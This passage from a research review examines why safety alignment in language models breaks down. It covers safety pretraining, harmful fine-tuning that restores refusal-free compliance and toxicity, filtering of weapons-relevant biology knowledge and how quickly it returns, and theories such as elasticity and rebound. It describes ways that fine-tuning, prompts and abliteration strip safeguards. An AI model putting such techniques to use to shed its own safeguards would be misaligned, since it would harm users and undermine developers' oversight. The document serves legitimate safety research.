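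After fine-tuning on mathematics, a model that had learned the tags in pretraining had a harmful compliance rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for one that had learned them only during instruction tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not eliminate unsafe behaviour acquired in pretraining.

The comparison isolates the effect of the tags less well than it seems to. The 8% figure matches that of the researchers' final model, which was also pretrained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education, whereas the other model had standard pretraining. If 8% does refer to the final model, some of the difference comes from those additions. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the result for the model pretrained on only the safest documents, which had little unsafe behaviour to learn in pretraining but still returned to it.

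The same group later studied when in pretraining to introduce this material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three models trained on only safe text until the rewritten, refusal and tagged material was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth trained on only safe text throughout.

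The best starting point depended on how the models produced their answers. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that had read only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that had started earlier, especially with the tags.

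Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety material, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The reported spread apparently covers only repeated sampling from one model per starting point, so repeating the pretraining might change whether 20% or 60% does better.

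The finding about the model pretrained only on safe text is better supported because it agrees with the earlier experiment, although the two studies share data and several researchers. Both studies suggest that a model can behave harmfully even when it was trained on little harmful text.

The study can't test another idea from the first paper, that risks absorbed early in pretraining are the hardest to remove, because none of the four models began with raw, unmarked web text. Testing it would require giving two models the same abusive documents, one at the start of pretraining and the other at the end, and comparing how easily the abusive style returned.

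### Later tests of safety-pretrained models

Safety pretraining has protected models much less against fine-tuning on harmful examples than against fine-tuning on mathematics. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, a standard one and one with filtered pretraining text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples. They also tested each model with other safeguards added. On average, the versions with filtered pretraining text were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and not consistently. They were substantially more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

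Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples could teach almost any model to comply with harmful requests, even one that had not already learned this behaviour. Using so many examples could therefore hide a real difference in how quickly the two models start to comply. Testing the claim about how much fine-tuning is needed requires comparing the models at 10 or 100 examples, where a behaviour already learned should have the greatest advantage over a new one.

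In 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the final safety-pretrained model on harmful examples. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did a model with standard pretraining, even though the fine-tuning data included a few safety examples. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, the rate was still above 60%.

Their own method inserts a short safety judgement after every passage of the pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. When the provider controlled both fine-tuning and prompting, the model complied with 0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without those controls, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Like the methods that protect refusals during fine-tuning, this method works well only while the provider stays in control.

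Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) interfered with the internal mechanism for refusal in the released models (*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*). Models trained on several kinds of safety data kept their refusals best, while those that relied on one kind lost them easily.

### Harmful answers from safe text

A model can learn to give harmful answers from text that contains none. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of drugs and outcomes, where they could control every sentence in the training text. They classed statements that a drug causes some outcome as harmless, even when the outcome was dangerous, because people need to know about side effects. They classed answers to the reverse question, which drug would cause a given outcome, as harmful only when the outcome was dangerous.

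They pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on different selections of this text, then trained them to refuse the harmful questions. One model's pretraining text never gave a dangerous outcome followed by the drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, this model gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the harmful questions. Its text did describe dangerous side effects, and it had learned from safe outcomes how to work backwards to a drug, so it could combine the two. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked no better, and the model trained on that text gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the questions.

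Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A filter that removes all the information a model could use to work out a harmful answer also removes a lot of useful knowledge.

The artificial world is much simpler than natural language, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real models. But the experiment shows that a harmful behaviour can appear after harmless fine-tuning even if pretraining contained no example of it. Offensive language seems at least as easy for a model to piece together. Novels, news reports and advice on bullying describe insults, name the groups that people insult and show how angry people talk, and a filter for abusive documents would keep most of that text.

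### Technical knowledge

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* concerned technical biology that overlaps with knowledge useful for building weapons. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, removing documents on the subject from some of the training sets. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, many of them wrongly flagged. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

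The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they weren't given answer options. With four options, one filtered model scored 34%, compared with 44% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The researchers suspect that models can use general tricks to answer multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. Filtering remained effective for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained little about the subject. Models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it quickly regained the knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

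The second test applied the same harmless fine-tuning to models that had learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and models that had not. Both kinds did badly on the questions before fine-tuning, so their outputs did not show which still had the knowledge. Fine-tuning could bring the answers back only in models that had learned them.

The filtered models could also answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed particular facts, but the models could still interpret text on the subject. Filtering therefore gives little protection when a model can search for the missing information. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included such a passage.

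More recent work suggests that missing knowledge can sometimes return much faster. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models of up to a billion parameters. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of the text. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is roughly 0.0005% of the text used to pretrain it.

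Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to reach a certain average prediction error on medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts. A model can lower its prediction error a good deal by learning how medical papers are written, without learning many facts. Medicine is also a broad subject that comes up in many kinds of documents, so more of it probably survived the filter. The results still show that filtering does not always make knowledge hard to restore.

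Filtering combined with active suppression worked much better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. When they applied an unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining, it needed only 1.5 times as many. As with refusals, what a model learns in pretraining seems to last better than a correction made afterwards.

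### Propensities and precise knowledge

Filtering seems to work for technical knowledge but not for harmful compliance, and O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that has not read them cannot easily supply it. A *propensity* is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as writing toxic text or attempting to comply with a harmful request, and needs no precise information. They conjecture that filtering can therefore build lasting safeguards only against knowledge. A model may even need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

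If this is right, the cheap return of an offensive style need not prove that pretraining stored it. How strongly a quick relapse supports storage depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{quick relapse} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{quick relapse} \mid \text{not stored})}$$

A model that never stored a technical fact has almost no chance of producing it after fine-tuning on examples that omit it, because the model has nowhere else to get the fact. A quick return is therefore very strong evidence of storage. Compliance with harmful requests may be about equally likely to return whether or not a model read harmful text in pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model pretrained on raw text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the one pretrained on the safest text complied with 43.8%, so the relapse would hardly help anyone guess which text a model had read. The same may be true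 of tone, since a model needs little information to choose among styles it can already piece together.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret the 2023 experiments. The harmful knowledge in the fine-tuned models' answers must have survived alignment, but fine-tuning could have created their tendency to share it.

The conjecture is still speculative for offensive language, because the experiments behind it measured compliance rather than tone. Harmless fine-tuning further trains an assistant to comply, so it can start to comply with harmful requests even if pretraining did not contribute to this. But fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions does not train it to be abusive. A model pretrained on very little abusive text might therefore lose its refusals after harmless fine-tuning but remain polite.

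A model's propensities can also persist through further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI affects how models later behave, and that these effects persist through post-training. After further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and programming, the models generally stayed about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training, rather than returning to their alignment levels at the end of pretraining. This is evidence that fine-tuned models do not always revert towards their base models. But the multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already seen, so the fine-tuning may have changed them less than new data would have. The study also did not measure abusive language.

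A relapse in a filtered model doesn't rule out storage either, because filtered text still contains some toxic text. If a filter misses toxic passages that make up just one token in ten thousand, a collection of 600 billion tokens still contains 60 million toxic tokens, far more than any of the fine-tuning sets that bring harmful behaviour back. The clean-text Olmo model scored 31 out of 100 for toxicity on the web prompts, although it was not trained on any 4chan posts. It may have learned to produce toxic text from abuse that remained in C4 or from harmless text about hostile people, and we can't tell which from its score.

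The Olmo models would be good subjects for a direct test of tone. They come in six versions pretrained on known amounts of abusive text, and Li, Chen and colleagues have already detoxified several of them with DPO. The remaining steps are to fine-tune them on harmless data, then on small numbers of abusive examples, and measure toxicity each time. If the relapse comes from abusive language stored during pretraining, the versions trained on more 4chan text should become abusive again after fewer examples, and their abuse should sound more like 4chan.

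## Theories of why so few examples suffice

Ten examples can't teach a model much about how to be offensive, but they may be enough to change which of its existing writing styles it uses. A simple, idealised calculation shows how this could work, though it does not describe how networks actually learn.

Suppose that a model can write in several registers, one of them offensive, and that alignment has left the odds of the offensive register at 1 to 1,000. The model treats each fine-tuning example as evidence about which register to use, and each example is four times as probable under the offensive register as under the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $n$ examples are

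$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{1}{1000} \times 4^n$$

Five examples bring the odds to about even, and ten bring them to about 1,000 to 1.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the offensive register. If alignment had cut the odds to 1 to 1,000,000, ten examples would still make them even. How strongly each example favours the offensive register matters much more. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.01 instead of 4, reaching even odds from 1 to 1,000 would take about 700 examples. Harmless data might have a similarly weak effect, if it favours the offensive register at all.

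Gradient training only resembles this calculation. Bayes' rule changes the odds but not the registers themselves, and it uses each example once. Gradient training adjusts weights that the registers share, so it can also change the registers, and a second pass over the same examples changes the model further.

Gradient training can also start much more slowly than Bayes' rule. Suppose the offensive register makes up a share $w$ of the model's output, and Bayes' rule would raise this share to $r$ after one example. The gradient with respect to the log odds is then $r - w$. In the example above this is about $0.004 - 0.001 = 0.003$, whereas Bayes' rule adds $\ln 4$, or 1.39, to the log odds. With a step size of 1, gradient training would move the log odds about 460 times less. The gradient approaches 1 only when an example is so unlike the model's usual output that $r$ is close to 1. Openly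 harmful examples may have such a large effect because an aligned model would almost never write them.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of alignment to the small amount of data used for it. They call a model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour *elasticity*. Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor. The higher the probability the model assigns to a token, the fewer bits it needs to encode that token, so the number of bits per token measures how well the model fits a dataset.

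They consider a large pretraining dataset, a smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and $l$ the size of the later data divided by the size of the alignment data. If $\gamma$ measures the fit to a dataset, their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{alignment}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right)$$

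when $k$ is very large and $l$ very small. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little further training should damage the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and a small dataset acts like a weak spring.

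For a numerical case, take a million pretraining passages, a tenth of them abusive, and a thousand polite alignment passages. Then add ten abusive passages. A model fitted to all the data together would produce abuse in proportion to its share of the total:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}001{,}000} = 9.9900\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{100{,}010}{1{,}001{,}010} = 9.9909\%$$

The model's average error on the alignment passages rises by about 0.00001 (measured with natural logarithms). On the pretraining passages it changes by about 0.00000001, a thousand times less, which is the ratio in the theorem.

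This case also shows why the theorem describes real training poorly. The thousand polite passages lowered the rate of abuse only from 10% to 9.99%, so the model was never aligned. The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, weighted by size. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another, and the most recent data has far more influence than its size would suggest. Otherwise, neither alignment training nor a hundred harmful examples could have much effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

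The theorem is also wrong that the fit to both datasets gets worse. In the numerical case, the fit to the pretraining passages slightly improved. In general, a model fitted jointly to two datasets already fits them combined as well as possible, so adding a tiny third dataset has almost no effect on their combined error. If the fit to one gets worse, the fit to the other must therefore get better. The error arises because the published proof omits a term about as large as its final result.

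The ratio of the two changes still holds after this correction, but which behaviour suffers now depends on which of the two datasets the new examples resemble more, not on the sizes of the datasets. Ten more polite passages, for example, would have improved the fit to the alignment data.

The other assumptions are less important. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution, and they consider this assumption the main limitation of the theory. They also assume that the datasets are independent, but harmful fine-tuning data clearly isn't independent of alignment data, since it often contains the same kinds of requests with the opposite answers.

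### Experiments on rebound

Ji and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on the proof. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama base models in three stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones. Training a later checkpoint on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but the difference ranged from 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229) down to 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721).

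They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the earliest checkpoint had already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons involved a return to the base model. The later checkpoints had also been trained on all the data the earlier ones had seen, which could make the earlier answers easy to learn regardless of any influence from pretraining.

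The second set of experiments tested *rebound*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models that had seen more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. The scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

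A pull towards the base model could explain why the models with more positive training lost their lead, but not why they fell behind the models with less. The theorem doesn't suggest this result either. More alignment data makes $k$ smaller, so alignment should weaken less relative to pretraining.

Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining showed the same pattern, both from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. However, larger and better-trained models tend to learn anything from fewer examples, so they would also learn the negative examples faster. The joint-fit model predicts the opposite effect for pretraining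 data. In the numerical case above, doubling the pretraining text would halve the effect of the ten abusive passages.

The most informative check reversed the order, training models first on unfavourable reviews and then on favourable ones. These models also rebounded, again more strongly at larger sizes, so rebound isn't specific to losing good behaviour. But in both orders, the second dataset directly trained the model to move in the direction it did, so these experiments can't distinguish a pull towards the base model from ordinary learning. Distinguishing them would require a neutral second dataset.

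### A rebound force and a driving force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) analyzed the training process instead of assuming a joint fit. They calculated how one small training step changes the probability that a model gives an aligned reply, and split that change into a *driving force*, which comes from the new data, and a *rebound force*, which depends only on the model's current predictions.

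The simplest case has one prompt and replies that are safe or unsafe. Assume that safe and unsafe replies always start with different tokens, so the first token settles which kind the model will give. Assume also that training on a token directly changes only that token's score, which the researchers call the identity kernel. Let $s$ be the probability of a safe reply, $a_i$ the share of safe replies that start with token $i$, $b_i$ the same share for unsafe replies, and $p_i$ the share of training examples that start with it. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in $s$ is

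$$\Delta s = \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving}} \;\underbrace{-\; s\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\textstyle\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}}\Big]$$

The sums of squares measure how concentrated the openings are. A model that always starts its safe replies the same way has $\sum_i a_i^2 = 1$, while one that divides them equally among ten openings has 0.1.

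Suppose that 80% of safe replies start with one token and 20% with another, which gives a concentration of 0.68. Suppose also that unsafe replies start with each of four tokens equally often, which gives 0.25. If the training data contains only unsafe replies with the same four opening tokens, the driving force is −0.25 throughout.

| Safe replies | Gating factor $s(1-s)$ | Rebound force | Driving force | Change in $s$, divided by $\eta$ |
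|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | −0.671 | −0.25 | −0.009 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.587 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.215 | −0.25 | −0.116 |
| 10% | 0.09 | +0.157 | −0.25 | −0.008 |

At 99% safety, the rebound force pushes towards unsafe replies more than twice as hard as the driving force from the data, but safety falls slowly because the gating factor is so small. Safety falls fastest near the middle of the range. By 10%, the rebound force has changed sign and nearly cancels the driving force.

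The gating factor corresponds to the slow start of gradient training in the example with registers. It also fits the harmful fine-tuning run on Llama-2, in which compliance rose fastest between the second and fourth updates. But the formula holds only for small changes, so it isn't reliable for a rise of 54 points in two updates.

The rebound force can be understood as a flattening of the model's predictions. Training on any text takes probability away from the tokens the model was most confident about. A model that nearly always refuses in the same words concentrates its probability on those words, so it can lose the most. This could explain how harmless data does damage. If the harmless examples opened with words the model hardly ever used for either kind of reply, the driving force would be close to zero, but the rebound force at 99% would still be −0.671.

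The rebound force also has no built-in connection to the base model. In this example, it disappears when

$$s = \frac{0.25}{0.68 + 0.25} \approx 27\%$$

because the two concentrations then balance. The base model's rate of safe replies does not enter the calculation, so it could just as well have been 5% or 60%. In a real network, the effect of pretraining could enter through the current predictions and through the way that learning one token changes others, but the formula doesn't guarantee a return.

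The full theorem covers whole replies and allows training on one token or prompt to affect others. It assumes that the pattern of these effects stays about the same during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues say that this assumption doesn't hold for pretraining, and that the theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data. They leave DPO and reinforcement learning to future work.

### Reversals in both directions

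If the rebound force can change sign, misaligned models should be as easy to reverse as aligned ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after briefly training them to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and in a separate misalignment test they fine-tuned models on bad advice and then good advice. In both tests, scores quickly returned to their starting levels, however long the first stage had lasted. Only a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment.

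This agrees with the finding that a single safety example can restore refusals. But the second stage trained the model directly towards the result, as the elasticity experiments did. Huang and colleagues call their experiments consistency checks because they could not measure the two forces in models of this size.

Another experiment tested the rebound force more directly. The researchers aligned models using four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence for every request to answers rewritten in ten styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or the harmless Alpaca data. In both cases, models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The theory had predicted this, because training on a narrow set of replies concentrates the model's predictions.

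The Alpaca result is the best evidence for rebound because the new data did not teach unsafe answers. It also suggests that developers could make refusals more durable by varying their wording. But the result could have another explanation, because the narrow and varied sets might differ in what they teach as well as in how concentrated they make the predictions. A model trained on one fixed sentence may have learned less about why the requests were harmful.

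### What earlier training leaves behind

A model can return to its original rate of unsafe replies without returning to its original state. Any small change in its output probabilities can be split into a shift between safe and unsafe replies and a redistribution within each group. A safety score measures only the shift between groups. Two models can therefore give unsafe replies equally often but differ in which unsafe replies they favour, or in how quickly they would learn to be safe.

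Huang and colleagues looked for such differences by training models a third time. They aligned models, reversed the alignment, and picked the checkpoints whose safety scores were within half a percentage point of the base model's. They then aligned these checkpoints again. The longer the first alignment had lasted, the faster the second one worked. They found the same pattern for emergent misalignment, which returned after a few steps of training on bad advice, and for positive and negative film reviews. Of these tests, the reviews are the closest to offensive tone because they concern how a model writes rather than what it agrees to do.

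The researchers also measured how well Gemma-2-2B predicted the original safe answers after its behaviour had returned to the base level. In one run, the base model's average log-probability per token was −1.376. For models that had been aligned and then reversed, it was −1.152 after the shortest first stage and −1.041 after the longest. The model with the longest first stage therefore assigned each token about 40% more probability, on average, than the base model did. The pattern was similar in the two repeat runs and for film reviews, but noisier for misalignment.

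Some of this improvement may have come from the reversal itself, because the second stage used the same kind of text. Learning to write unfavourable film reviews should also make favourable ones easier to predict. That wouldn't easily explain why a longer first stage had a larger lasting effect, unless those models also needed a longer second stage to return to the baseline.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can undo a behaviour without removing all trace of it. The theory doesn't establish the same for pretraining, because its central assumption fails there. Pretraining on abusive web text (the first stage) may still leave a trace that survives detoxification (the second), which would explain why a few offensive examples (the third) quickly bring back an offensive style.

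### Program length as a measure of superficiality

Neither theory gives a way to measure how much information it takes to change a model's behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose one. They define the *complexity* of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches it. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

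$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

In its formal version, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. The program's length does not include the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of fine-tuning examples or a small set of added weights, together with the code to use them. Prompts, small datasets and small weight changes had each served as separate evidence for the hypothesis, and this definition measures all three by program length.

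The researchers tested school mathematics, translation from English to French and instruction following. Pretraining such models takes terabytes of text, but with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the base version of Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the mathematics problems. With a 151-kilobyte program, the size of an ordinary image, it solved 78.4%.

Post-training then made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million for instruction following. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The programs were therefore roughly 500 times shorter for mathematics and 2,500 times shorter for instruction following, and the post-trained models scored at least as high. Post-training had included the training data for both tests, which may account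 for some of this.

All the lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. A shorter one may always exist.

The tasks did not include toxicity, and "alignment" here means adapting a model to a task rather than making it safe. But the measure still suits the question of why so few examples suffice. In the example with registers, moving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:1 takes about ten bits of evidence, and each example supplies two, so about five examples are enough. A system prompt that makes an aligned model write toxic text is also a short program, and OpenAI's models in 2023 were vulnerable to such prompts.

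Measuring the complexity of toxicity would require a carefully chosen task, because a program that answers everything with the same insult is a few dozen bytes long, needs no language model and would score very well on a toxicity classifier. A better task would require fluent abuse that fits the conversation, or the same offensive continuations that the base model would have given. One could then compare the shortest programs found for the base model, the aligned model and a model pretrained on filtered text. If the program for the aligned model were only slightly longer than the one for the base model, that would support the claim that the toxic style comes back with little fine-tuning.

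However, a short program would not show that the model had stored the style, because the model might be able to assemble it easily from other things it knows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest also using their measure when deciding whether to release a model's weights. If access to the weights hardly shortens the program for a dangerous task, releasing them does not make that task much easier.

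### Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Some researchers think the superficial alignment hypothesis is true of style but false of ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to about 10,000 examples of particular tasks. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

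They also showed that judging answers by their style can mislead. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of test problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o was asked to choose the better response, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%.

For offensive language, this criticism supports the hypothesis. If a hundred examples are enough to learn a format, they may also be enough to learn a tone, and insulting someone takes little reasoning. But the formats in this study were ways of laying out an answer, so the comparison with tone is only an analogy.

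Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition already allows for continued improvement, because a short program can reach good performance on a task even if the best possible performance needs a much longer one. This answers the objection but leaves the formal hypothesis a matter of degree, since they do not say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* is the only study in this debate that tested toxicity. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its output layer, the final step that turns internal activity into a score for each token. The researchers trained this layer in two Llama-2 base models to imitate the chat versions and left the rest of each model unchanged.

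| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Unsafe replies on AdvBench | School mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.77 | 0.66 | 3.7% | 34% |
| With new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.85 | 0.80 | 6.6% | 23% |
| With new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.6% | 55% |
| Chat version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.4% | 71% |

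The new output layer removed all the measured toxicity but closed only part of the gap in mathematics. Every earlier layer was unchanged from pretraining, including any components that promote abuse, so a model can score zero for toxicity with those components intact. Meta's own alignment could have left them intact and produced the same score, but this result doesn't show that it did.

A prompt containing a few example conversations also brought toxicity to zero in both base models, without changing any weights. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples slightly raised the base models' toxicity, to 0.86 and 0.91. These scores may reflect refusals more than tone. A model that has learned to open with a refusal will not go on to write hateful text, and the new output layer matched the chat model most closely in about the first ten tokens of a reply.

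The researchers also attached the new layer to a model whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning, and recovered 88% of the effect of alignment. This is another case of quick recovery, though the layer is not small, with about 131 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that changing only the output layer gave long programs and poor results on their own tasks. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can express.

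### Whether a model returns to its base state

The theories differ most over where a model ends up after its alignment fails. Elasticity predicts that the model will move towards the base model, slow down as it gets close and stop there. In Huang and colleagues' account, the end point depends on the new data, how concentrated the model's predictions are and its earlier training, so the base model is one of many possible end points. Task complexity measures how much information a change takes and does not predict where a model will go without being steered.

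Several results are hard to explain by elasticity. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Gemma-2B became much more toxic than its base model, so it can't simply have returned to the base model's behaviour. After harmless fine-tuning, the model pretrained on only the safest documents complied with harmful requests at least as often as the one pretrained on the raw mixture, although it had much less harmful behaviour to return to. Huang and colleagues also point out that a pull towards the base model can't fully explain the traces they found, though they consider their findings compatible with one.

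Comparisons of whole output distributions give mixed results. After Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on randomly chosen Dolly records, its outputs were closer to the base model's (a distance of 0.15) than to the aligned model's (0.23), but Llama-3.1-8B stayed much closer to its aligned version. Qwen's base and aligned models may have been similar before fine-tuning, which would make its result less informative.

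They also checked whether the examples with the largest gradients move the weights along the line between the aligned model and the base model, looking only at the thousand weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. The match was weak in the last layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.28, and absent in the middle layers. They regard this as preliminary support for elasticity and note that their method of choosing examples works whether or not the idea is right.

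Fine-tuning on a neutral dataset would distinguish the theories better. Researchers could train one copy of a base model to be less toxic and another to be more toxic, then fine-tune both on the same harmless text. If elasticity is right, the two copies should approach the base model's toxicity from opposite sides, and their offensive continuations should come to resemble the base model's. If Huang and colleagues are right, the copies could settle at other levels, and each should keep a trace of its earlier training that helps it return faster to its old behaviour.
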